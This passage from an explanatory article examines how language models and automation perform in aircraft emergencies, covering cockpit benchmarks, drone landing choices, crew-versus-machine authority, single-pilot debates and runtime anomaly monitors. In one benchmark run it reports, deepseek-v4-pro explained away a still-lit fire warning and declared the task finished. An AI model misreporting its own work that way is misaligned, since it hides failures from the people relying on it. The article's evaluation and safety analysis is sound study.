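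Most of the failed runs still achieved the main goals of the procedure, which Yuan and colleagues marked as critical in each task. Of the 1,604 failed runs across all the models, 1,068 met every critical goal but left something else undone, 516 missed a critical goal, and 20 finished the task but broke a safety rule. For GPT-5.6-sol, 54 of 60 failures were of the first kind, so it met every critical goal in at least 97% of its runs. Its 72.6% success rate is therefore a low estimate of how often the people on board would have survived, although a forgotten switch can still cause trouble later in a flight.

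The models could often perform the steps they left out. In 88% of the cases where GPT-5.6-sol omitted a step, it had performed that step in another run of the same task. Pilots use checklists to prevent this kind of lapse, and a model could use one too. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to a flight simulator and had it retrieve the relevant manuals and emergency procedures before advising the pilot. Nobody appears to have tried this on Yuan and colleagues' tasks, so it is unknown how much a handbook would raise the scores.

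### Good reasons for the wrong aircraft

Some errors came from reasoning. Yuan and colleagues read 557 failed runs by four models that had written out their reasons. In 39% of these runs, the model gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. This table lists the recurring reasons, each given by at least three of the four models.

| Emergency | What the models did | Their reason | What the handbook requires |
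|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fire, Cessna | Opened the cabin vents with the fire warning still on | To clear the smoke | Keep the vents closed until the fire is certainly out |
| Voltage too high, Cessna | Left the first avionics circuit on | The crew needs radios and navigation | Switch it off immediately |
| Engine fire, Piper | Closed the cowl flap, which lets cooling air through the engine compartment | To starve the fire of air | Open it |
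| Propeller turning too fast, Piper | Shut the engine down | The propeller's speed regulator must have failed | Reduce throttle and airspeed, and keep the engine running |

Anyone who knew about aircraft in general but had never read these two handbooks might do the same. Better models made fewer mistakes overall, but these errors tended to persist. Each ten-point advantage in overall success rate came with an advantage of only about four points on the 20 tasks affected by shared errors, compared with 12 points on the remaining tasks. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on the affected tasks and 80% on comparison tasks that weak models had found equally hard.

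This limits an obvious remedy, running several copies of a model and comparing their answers. Comparison would catch many forgotten steps, because the copies would often forget different ones. It would help much less with mistaken beliefs that all the copies share, and here even models from different companies shared them.

A worse problem appeared in one run on the electrical fire, where deepseek-v4-pro explained away evidence that the fire was still burning. It had left the standby battery connected, which in this simulation kept the fire going. It then read the fire warning five more times, wrote that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things", opened the vents, restored the power and declared the task finished with the warning still on. A handbook might have prevented the first mistake. An unprecedented failure would have no handbook entry, so the aircraft's response would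 be the main evidence that an idea was wrong, and a model that explained it away could not improvise safely.

*AeroCopilotBench* tests known procedures, and its design rules out most improvisation. The simulator responds only to actions its designers programmed, so using a control in a new way could not work. Departing from the handbook would also usually count as a failure, even when it was justified. If Qantas 32 had been one of the tasks, the crew would probably have lost marks for refusing to transfer fuel.

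The 12 models also don't include any of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 series or Google's Gemini 4, all of which would probably score higher. Testing them in the cockpit would be more informative than quizzing them on aviation, because knowledge doesn't predict performance there well. Six of the 12 models each answered between 74 and 89% of 1,200 multiple-choice questions correctly, but their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12 to 59%.

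### Choosing somewhere to land

Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, had a model pick a landing place that nobody had listed in advance, a task closer to Sullenberger's. A simulated drone over a city has to land at once. Ordinary vision software finds flat areas in the image from the drone's downward camera, and a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, ranks up to five of them. Ordinary control software then flies the drone above the top-ranked one. The model checks the site again and either confirms it or restarts the process.

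In two prepared scenes, each with a clear rooftop and a cluttered one, the system landed safely every time when it used GPT-5. Fog and rain made almost no difference. The researchers then started the drone from 20 points across the city, where there was often no obvious choice, and it landed safely 15 times. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%.

Two of the five failures were landings on cluttered rooftops and two were on highways. In the fifth, the drone ran out of attempts. For six rounds, the model chose parts of the same highway and then rejected them because of traffic. It eventually moved to a usable roof, but rejected it after mistaking some pipes for birds. The published prompts don't list the sites the model has already rejected, which may explain some of the repetition. In another flight, the model identified "potential oncoming traffic" on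 an empty highway but gave the danger too little weight and chose the site anyway.

Unlike Tekaslan and Atkins's planner, which could choose only among listed airports, this system can consider a roof, a field or a levee that nobody has listed, because its model reads pictures. But the drone was undamaged, and Ortiz and colleagues assumed that its camera, distance sensor and motors worked. The model had to revise the goal, one of the abilities on the checklist from decision research, without having to find out what the aircraft could still do.

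Ordinary software is also a better choice for the calculations. In *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict an aircraft's next position and attitude from recordings of real flights in light aircraft. A specialised forecasting program had an average error of 7.01, compared with 11 to 14 for the language models it was compared with. The gap widened during climb and approach, when speed, height and flap settings change together. The models included GPT-4o and are now old, but even a much better one would have little reason to estimate a glide path itself when it could use a dedicated program.

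### How many replies fit into an emergency

In the drone study, the average reply took 3.8 seconds with the fastest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 25.8 seconds with GPT-5. A safe landing in the city took 2.2 rounds on average. With two replies per round, GPT-5 would have needed roughly:

2.2 × 2 × 25.8 ≈ 114 seconds

A drone can hover for those two minutes, but an airliner without engines keeps losing height. The next table uses the same two reply times to show how many replies a model could have given during some of the emergencies described earlier. Newer models may be faster, or may take longer because they reason at greater length.

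| Emergency | Time | Replies at 3.8 seconds | Replies at 25.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransAsia 235, until the captain named the wrong engine | 5 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| US Airways 1549, until the captain first mentioned the river | About 1 minute | 15 | 2 |
| US Airways 1549, until touchdown | 3.5 minutes | 55 | 8 |
| United 232, until touchdown | 44 minutes | About 690 | About 100 |
| Qantas 32, working through the checklists | 50 minutes | About 790 | About 115 |

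GPT-5.6-sol averaged 13.4 turns per task in *AeroCopilotBench*. Yuan and colleagues count turns rather than seconds, but at these speeds 13.4 turns would take between 51 seconds and nearly six minutes. At the slower speed, the model would not have finished an ordinary checklist before US Airways 1549 landed in the river.

On United 232, a slow model would have had time to reason about the failure but would have been too slow to work the throttles. Each cycle of the phugoid, the aircraft's slow rise and fall, takes about 50 seconds, so a correction that arrives 26 seconds late could push the aircraft the wrong way. A model could still have suggested steering by thrust and left the throttles to a fast controller like the one NASA tested on the MD-11. That controller would have had to be on board already, unless the model could have written one during the flight.

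A more modest use for language models could be sorting alerts in an emergency like Qantas 32. Sarter and colleagues list floods of alerts among the situations that will still need human pilots, because someone has to filter out the irrelevant ones. This now looks like one of their weaker examples, since a model could read all the alerts and procedures in a single reply and point out which ones depended on the same damaged wing. The tests above do not cover floods of alerts, so they don't show whether it would pick the right ones.

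Ortiz and colleagues accessed GPT-5 over the internet, and an aircraft with damaged electrical systems might lose that connection. A smaller model could run on board, but the smallest GPT-5 model chose the clear rooftop in only 20% of trials in one of the prepared scenes. InternVL 2.5, which ran on a local computer, did much better and replied in 8.6 seconds, though the researchers did not test it in complete landings.

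### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a language model has to keep an aircraft flying after an invented failure that no procedure covers. Famous accidents are a poor substitute because models were probably trained on accounts of them. A model that suggested steering a DC-10 with its engines might be reproducing what Al Haynes did in 1989. The suggestion would help the passengers just as much, but it would not show that the model could have produced the idea without that example.

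An invented failure should also include some false readings, since the instruments may be part of what has failed. On Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, one of three units that supply flight data began sending false spikes, and the flight computers twice pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. The captain worked out that his display was unreliable and flew using the first officer's. In *AeroCopilotBench*, however, the models dismissed a true fire warning. A model that trusted every instrument would have avoided that error but could have been misled on Qantas 72.

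Better evidence that models can investigate something new comes from outside aviation. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research, a task somewhat like choosing what to try next on a damaged aircraft. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its computing budget as the human experts did, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, so a judgement based on the models of early 2026 may already be too pessimistic.

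The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. The crew of United 232 got much slower feedback from the throttles. A bad experiment also does more harm in a damaged aircraft than on a computer, because it uses up altitude rather than computing time and may be impossible to undo.

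## Choosing who has authority outside the design envelope

An AI system may handle one part of an emergency well and another part badly. Rules on authority therefore have to specify, for each kind of decision, whose command the aircraft follows when the crew's conflicts with the system's. There are five main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Whose command counts | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
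| The automation withdraws | The crew's, for everything | An autopilot that disconnects after a fault |
| The automation overrides the crew in narrow cases | The machine's, for one kind of danger | Protection against stalling or hitting the ground |
| The machine stabilises the aircraft while people choose goals and methods | The machine's for fast corrections, the crew's for the rest | NASA's thrust-controlled MD-11 |
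| The AI decides and people may veto | The crew's, if they object in time | An automatic landing system with a conscious pilot on board |
| The AI acts alone | The machine's | The same system with an unconscious pilot |

All of these examples involve programmed automation, so they can't show how well a learned controller or a language model would fly. They do show what can happen when a machine has the power to carry out its own commands.

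US rules give the pilot in command final authority over a flight and allow that pilot to break other rules as far as an emergency requires. But this legal authority is of little use to a pilot whose controls do not respond.

### Leaving everything to the crew

Autopilots usually disconnect when they lose data they need. Software may do harm in conditions its designers never considered, while pilots can look outside and compare instruments. Disconnecting also makes it clear who is responsible.

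But the crew takes over at a bad moment, often without knowing why the automation disconnected. The pilots of Air France 447 lost an airworthy aircraft after its autopilot disconnected. Handing over control also fails if the pilots are unconscious, and it can deprive a conscious crew of automation that still works. If United 232 had carried a thrust controller like NASA's, switching it off because the situation was abnormal would have left Dennis Fitch working the throttles by hand.

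On many modern airliners, some automation stays active after the pilot disconnects the autopilot. On an Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends a request to the flight control computers, which still calculate how far to move the control surfaces.

### Qantas 72: an override based on false data

On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that one of the aircraft's three data units began sending false readings. The autopilot disconnected within two seconds, and the captain took manual control. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

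The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. It lost 690 feet before he returned it to its assigned height. Less than three minutes after the first dive, it pitched down again, less steeply, and again did not respond to the pilot for at least two seconds. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, most of them when the first dive threw them around the cabin.

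The false readings included the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers lower the nose. The computers received three independent measurements and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed greatly from the others, they used a stored value instead of new data for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single false spike, but the computers could accept a second spike that came 1.2 seconds after the first.

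Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the false reading is 50. If the false reading enters the average, the computers work with:

(2 + 50) ÷ 2 = 26 degrees

They would then lower the nose of an aircraft that was nowhere near a stall.

Airbus had introduced the flaw while correcting an earlier problem with the same calculation. Its safety analysts had identified the danger that false data could push the nose down, but had not foreseen this way it could happen. Nobody had known the data unit could fail like this, and the ATSB found only three such failures in 128 million hours of operation. Testing every possible pattern of inputs was impractical.

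The flaw is known to have pushed an aircraft's nose down on only one flight in 28 million flight hours. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, which means it may occur no more than about once in 10 million hours, so the design met the standard. The computers had two correct measurements throughout. A machine's estimate of the aircraft's state can therefore be wrong even when good data is available, and an approved safety analysis does not rule this out.

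The captain had noticed that his display was fluctuating while the first officer's and the standby instruments were steady. That gave him a better picture than the computers had, although he didn't know what had caused the dives. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, partly because they thought the aircraft might dive again.

### The 737 MAX: an override that kept repeating

On Qantas 72, the aircraft soon responded to the captain again after each uncommanded pitch-down, so he could recover. But a system on Boeing's 737 MAX could repeat its nose-down command until the crew lost control.

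The MAX had large engines mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. To offset this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. In the original design, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS could start again.

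On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft hit the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

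Pilots could disable MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, had the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, and its safety case assumed that crews would recognise the stabiliser's movement and respond within seconds. The crews also had to deal with false stall warnings and disagreeing speed displays. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads made the stabiliser very hard to move by hand. They apparently restored the power to use the motor, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

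A crew that can disconnect an automated system may still lose the aircraft if they can't identify what to disconnect or if the system has already moved the controls too far. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

### When an override is worth having

False activations do not prove that overrides are a bad idea, because crews also miss real dangers. Leaving aside injuries on flights that survive, an override prevents more crashes than it causes if:

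r × c > f × k

Here r is how often the real danger arises per flight hour, c is the share of those cases in which the crew would crash but the override would save them, f is how often the override activates falsely, and k is the share of false activations that end in a crash.

Suppose a stall threatens once in 10 million hours and the override would prevent a crash in half of those cases. The override then prevents 5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour. Suppose also that it activates falsely once in 28 million hours, the rate from Qantas 72, and that one in 100 false activations causes a crash. The override then causes about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ crashes per hour, so it prevents roughly 140 crashes for each one it causes.

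On the 737 MAX, two of the three flights known to have had false MCAS activations crashed. If we set k to two-thirds and keep the other numbers the same, the ratio falls from 140 to about two. A false activation rate just over twice as high would then cancel the benefit, and a system that relies on one sensor is likely to have a much higher rate than one that compares three. The figures for real stalls are invented, but the comparison suggests that limiting what a false activation can do is at least as important as making it rare.

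### Avoiding the ground in an F-16

The US Air Force has an override with a much better record. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts a fighter's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

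*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a case in which the pilot had passed out, so nobody on board could have objected to Auto-GCAS's manoeuvre or done it instead. Pilots who are awake can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

Three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, which would avoid about 74 per cent of all F-16 deaths (0.75 × 0.98). The laboratory is promoting its own technology, and a count of saves does not include false activations or crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the saves are good evidence for this kind of authority. The software acts on one danger, waits until a pilot in control would normally have reacted, and returns control within seconds.

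Software that overrides the pilot to pull the aircraft up would be less trustworthy on a damaged aircraft. Its prediction of when to act depends on how sharply the aircraft can pull up, so with a damaged wing it might start too late or pull too hard. An override that works well inside the design envelope needs a way to detect when its assumptions have failed.

### Letting the machine hold the aircraft steady

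In the third arrangement, software makes the fast corrections and people decide where to go and how to use what still works. Embraer's new automatic take-off system divides the work similarly in ordinary flight. *Planes already fly themselves. Computers can help them take off now too* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that Brazil's aviation agency certified the system for the E195-E2 airliner. The pilot sets the throttle and steers along the runway, while the software controls pitch and bank as the aircraft leaves the ground and begins to climb.

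For damaged aircraft, this arrangement best fits the evidence from the controllers and crews. NASA's software damped the phugoid far better than pilots did, but it was Al Haynes who thought of steering with thrust. This is why the division has to leave "methods" to people. If the software on a damaged DC-10 had accepted only a heading and an altitude, and tried to reach them with dead control surfaces, the crew's idea would have been useless.

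Crews who rely on stabilising software have to know what it can still do, and the software itself might be what has failed, as on Qantas 72. They therefore need a simpler control mode to fall back on. The Air Astana pilots whose ailerons worked backwards found their Embraer easier to fly after switching to direct mode. But on United 232, a working thrust controller would have been better than manual control, so crews should be able to reject one automatic function without losing the others.

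### A veto, or no human check

Letting an AI act unless people veto its decision is faster than having it ask for permission. It also keeps a second opinion, if the crew has time to form one. On US Airways 1549, a 30-second veto period would have used a seventh of the three and a half minutes available. The simulator pilot who waited 35 seconds before turning back failed to reach LaGuardia. With a two-second veto period, a surprised crew would probably do nothing, and the AI would in effect act alone.

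Software could also veto pilots' actions. On TransAsia 235, it could have refused to cut off the good engine's fuel until both pilots confirmed the action. It should probably not refuse permanently, because a sensor might report that an engine is healthy when it is on fire.

Garmin Autoland comes closest to an aircraft that decides alone. It chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands. It can start automatically, or a passenger can press a button. In October 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported only one recorded activation in a real emergency. It came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure. The two pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged because the cabin air had become too thin. It landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver.

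AIN (2026) adds that the pilots stayed conscious and chose to leave Autoland engaged. They could therefore have overridden the system in its only real use, but they had good reason not to, since thin air can impair judgement without the person noticing. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first use. The figure of 2,500 installations counts how many owners have bought Autoland, so it isn't evidence of how reliable the system is in an emergency.

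Garmin also designed Autoland for an incapacitated pilot in an aircraft that still flies normally. An AI acting alone in a crippled aircraft would also have to identify the damage and choose between risks, and nobody else could correct a mistaken diagnosis. The case for letting an AI act alone is strongest when the alternative is no pilot at all, as in an air taxi that has lost its link to the ground. In the World Economic Forum article on air taxis, Yi asks who would define "safest" for such a machine, and proposes that it record the information it received, the options it considered and its reason for choosing one. Those records would help investigators and engineers afterward, but not the passengers on that flight.

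### Five questions that decide it

The cases above suggest five questions for choosing between the arrangements:

- **How much time remains?** If the aircraft will hit the ground before a person can respond, only a machine can help.
- **Whose picture of the aircraft is still valid?** Someone with steady instruments should not lose to software with a faulty sensor, and an unconscious pilot has no picture at all.
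- **Can the action be undone?** A brief pull-up at a safe height can be. Shutting down the last engine close to the ground usually can't.
- **Do goals conflict?** Auto GCAS has one aim that nearly everyone shares. Choosing between a river and a runway beyond a crowded city puts different people at risk.
- **Who can inspect the damage?** The second officer on Qantas 32 saw fuel streaming from the wing, which helped the crew decide against a fuel transfer.

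The table applies them to four flights.

| Question | F-16 with an unconscious pilot | Qantas 72 | US Airways 1549 | United 232 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds to impact | Two minutes from the first false data to the first dive | 3.5 minutes to touchdown | 44 minutes to touchdown |
| Valid picture | The machine's | The captain's, after he compared displays | Both had one of the aircraft's motion; the captain could also see the river | The crew's, since they knew the controls were dead |
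| Undoing the action | Easy, once the aircraft had climbed | The captain regained the height but could not undo the injuries | Impossible, once too low to reach a runway | Possible but slow with the throttles; impossible in the last seconds |
| Conflicting goals | None | None | People on the ground and people on board | A longer runway and fewer difficult turns |
| Inspection | No damage to inspect | The crew could compare instruments but not see the fault | No time to look | Fitch looked at the wings from the cabin |
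| Suitable arrangement | The machine overrides | The crew overrules the faulty protection | The machine prevents a stall and estimates the glide; the captain chooses where to land | A fast controller works the throttles; the crew chooses the method and the runway |

On both the F-16 and Qantas 72, the automation acted within seconds, but it was right only on the F-16. Lack of time therefore justifies automatic action only when the machine's data are sound. When nobody can tell whether the pilot's or the machine's information is valid, it is safer to take a small, reversible action and then check how the aircraft responds.

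In the US Airways 1549 column, the conflict between goals is the main reason for leaving the choice to the captain. An AI might calculate the chance of reaching a runway more accurately than a captain could, but an estimate of, say, 60 per cent doesn't determine how much risk to people in the city is acceptable in return. Regulators could set a rule for that in advance, and the AI could then apply it faster than a captain. No such rule appears to have been published, so the captain has to make the judgement in flight.

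The answers in the table are also easier to see in hindsight than they were in the cockpit. An AI allowed to act only when its own data are valid still needs a way to check their validity, and the faulty data unit on Qantas 72 labelled its false angle-of-attack readings as valid.

### The dispute over one pilot in the cockpit

Four of the five arrangements assume that a capable person is available. According to EASA, Europe requires two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 to relax this during the cruise through *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot flies while the other rests. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing.

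Airbus argues that pilots could organise their time better and get more rest. The design would also shift some authority to the machine. An industry source quoted in Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) said that an A350 flown this way would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that keeps working in more situations than it does now.

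EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate this. One of their main concerns was the loss of cross-checking. After an engine failure, for example, a lone pilot has to identify the failed engine with no one to question the choice. They thought software might check some predictable tasks but found no solution for the rest.

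They were also concerned about a pilot falling ill alone. They put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. If we treat that as a rate per flight hour and count a crash as the result of any failure to cope, the backup could fail no more than once in 1,000 such events to meet the usual limit for catastrophes:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

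The backup would include detecting the illness, keeping the aircraft safe and waking the other pilot. Rutten and colleagues cite an average of 90 seconds for a colleague to notice the illness, and found that existing sensors were less accurate than a person, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots take one a little more than every two hours on average, and the single-pilot periods in the study's concept lasted two and a half hours.

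The researchers found that most of an airline's costs would stay the same, and they did not expect a financial benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer duty periods.

The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of some of their planned systems, so the study shows only that the case for one pilot was unproven with known technology, not that it would be unsafe. EASA drew a similar conclusion and wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" and prove its benefits with two pilots before anyone considers removing one. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency had originally planned to decide in 2027. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, thinks Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may remain at the research stage for some years without regulators' support.

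EASA is still preparing for more autonomous machines, however. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency's June 2026 guidance on AI extends to "advanced automation", including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

Pilots' unions oppose any reduction in cockpit crew. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), calls the second pilot a critical layer of monitoring and cross-checking. It cites the EASA study but goes further, describing the risks as "beyond tolerable levels". A lawyer for the North American pilots' union ALPA says other countries should address fatigue by adopting better rest rules (Francis 2025, in *RCO Update*). Francis also reports that 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators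 signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. In December 2026 the ITF joined the unions' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, engineers and ground staff.

The unions want to protect jobs and the manufacturers want to sell products, so neither side's confidence is good evidence. The unions' point about cross-checking is sound, but TransAsia 235 showed that a second pilot can miss the first pilot's errors. If software caught such errors more reliably, the case for two pilots would be weaker. That software could first be tried alongside a two-pilot crew, as EASA proposes.

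The FAA, the US regulator, has ended exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations approved for two, effective 29 September 2026 (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) puts the number affected at roughly 1,250 aircraft. *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) lists fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions among the reasons. These are business jets, many of them decades old, so their record is weak evidence about a new A350. The breaches are more relevant, because single-pilot cruise would also depend on crews following special conditions, including staying out of decisions until they are fully awake.

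Removing a pilot from the cockpit would also change the answers to the five questions. A lone pilot has to stay strapped in and can't go back to look at a wing. That pilot would have to fly, compare displays and answer the cabin crew, at least until the other pilot was awake and understood the problem. An AI might take over some of that work, but the manufacturer would have to show that the AI could do it during the kind of failure that had woken the second pilot.

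## Detecting the limit and handing over control

When a crew and a machine share authority, someone or something has to notice when the machine has left the conditions it was built for. The machine's own data may not reveal this, as Qantas 72 showed, so engineers can add a *runtime monitor*, a separate check that runs during operation and tests whether the controller is still in conditions where it can be trusted.

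### Comparing predicted and measured motion

One kind of monitor contains a model of the healthy aircraft. From the current motion and the latest commands, it predicts what the sensors should read a moment later. The gap between measurement and prediction is called the *residual*:

r = y − ŷ

Here y is the measurement and ŷ is the prediction. Suppose the pilot starts a turn and the model predicts a roll rate of 5 degrees per second, but the sensors measure 1. The residual is −4. If gusts and sensor noise normally give residuals a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5, this one is eight standard deviations from zero, so gusts and noise are very unlikely to explain it.

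Many faults are less obvious, and the designer has to decide how much evidence to wait for. The table compares three rules, assuming ten readings a second with independent noise in each. The small fault shifts the residual by 2σ and the large one by 5σ.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, small fault | Average delay, large fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3σ | 37 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
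| Three in a row beyond 3σ | 1,400 hours | 30 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Four in a row beyond 3σ | 520,000 hours | 3 minutes | 0.4 seconds |

Waiting for more readings takes almost no extra time when the fault is large, but it can use up most of the crew's available time when the fault is small. False alarms would also be more frequent in practice than in the table, because a gust lasts for seconds and pushes several readings the same way.

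A large residual does not show where the fault is, since a dead aileron and a broken roll sensor could both produce the −4. There can also be a fault when the residual is small. If an elevator freezes in smooth cruise, the residual may stay near zero until somebody tries to climb.

### Unfamiliar data and unfamiliar scenes

A residual appears only after the aircraft has moved. Comparing several models can give an earlier warning. Engineers might train five networks on the same flights, each from a different random start, and use each one to predict what a planned turn would do. Where the training data were plentiful, the predictions should nearly agree. If they range from a gentle roll to a violent one, the data probably did not cover this case, and the controller can avoid the turn. But the networks can agree and still be wrong. If the simulator left out an effect, as NASA's did with the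 airflow into the F-15's engines, none of the networks could have learned it.

Another approach measures how far the present situation is from anything in the records. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, did this with descriptions of scenes. A small language model turns each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar descriptions get similar lists. The monitor compares the current embedding, e, with every stored embedding eᵢ from normal operation:

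s = −max (e · eᵢ) ÷ (|e| |eᵢ|)

The fraction is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction, so s is near −1 for a familiar scene and rises as the scene becomes less familiar. The monitor raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that 95% of normal scenes score below it.

That threshold flags about 5% of normal scenes by design. The check ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, so it would raise an average of one false alarm per second (20 × 0.05), though the alarms would cluster because successive scenes look alike. This is tolerable if an alarm only makes the drone slow down for a closer look.

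A larger language model takes the closer look and decides whether the strange thing is dangerous. In one set of written scenarios about an air taxi, a single flying bird counted as normal and a large swarming flock did not. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

While the large model is running, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach each of its emergency landing sites. With this method, the drone reached the site the model selected in all 500 simulated scenarios. It did so in 23% of scenarios with an earlier planner that did not account for the model's delay, and in 15% with one that started planning only after the danger appeared.

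Those figures measure whether the drone reached the chosen place, not whether the choice was good. The simulation also allowed the model 1.5 seconds to answer, but GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, the version with the best judgement, took 18.9 seconds on average when Sinha and colleagues timed it. That is too slow for the plan that worked every time. Newer models have not removed this problem, since GPT-5 was even slower in Ortiz and colleagues' drone tests. The method's mathematical guarantee also assumes that the drone responds to commands as its equations predict, so the method suits hazards at the landing site much better than damage to the aircraft.

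### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Even a very good monitor will mostly raise false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Suppose that one flight in 10 million has an unprecedented failure. The monitor detects every one of them, but it also gives a false alarm once in 100,000 flights. Over 10 million flights, that makes:

- 1 true alarm
- 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 false alarms

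An alarm by itself would then have a 1 in 101 chance of being real. With these invented figures, false alarms would have to be a hundred times rarer for an alarm to be as likely true as false.

A second check could reduce the number of false alarms for each real one from 100 to about 11, if it performed as GPT-4 did on the air-taxi scenarios, passing 10% of false alarms and 89% of real ones. This assumes that the second check does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

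Crews would also have little opportunity to learn how far to trust the alarm, because a pilot who made 15,000 flights in a career would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of ever encountering it.

If false alarms outnumber real failures 100 to 1, a response is worth making only if it does more than 100 times as much good in a real failure as it does harm in a false alarm. Showing the crew which readings disagree would easily meet that test, as would delaying a descent for a minute, calling back a resting pilot or moving the controls gently to see whether they respond. Shutting down an engine or landing at once on a short runway would require more evidence, though it may arrive within seconds. If the alarm follows a loud bang and the aircraft no longer responds, a real failure is much more likely.

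Switching off the automation can be dangerous even when pilots are there to take over, as the crash of Air France 447 showed.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the *pitot probes*, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators BEA, describes what followed.

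| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust; the copilot in the right seat took the controls |
| 11 | The other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The speed on the left display became correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning began to sound continuously; the pilot flying selected full thrust and kept raising the nose |
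| About 60 | All three speed displays agreed again |
| About 97 | The captain came back; the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 263 | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

The disagreement between the speeds also switched the flight computers to alternate law, a mode that interprets the sidestick differently and lacks the usual protection against stalling. The pilot flying moved the stick nearly from side to side and raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to around 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The BEA attributed the excessive movements to startle and shock at the disconnection, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

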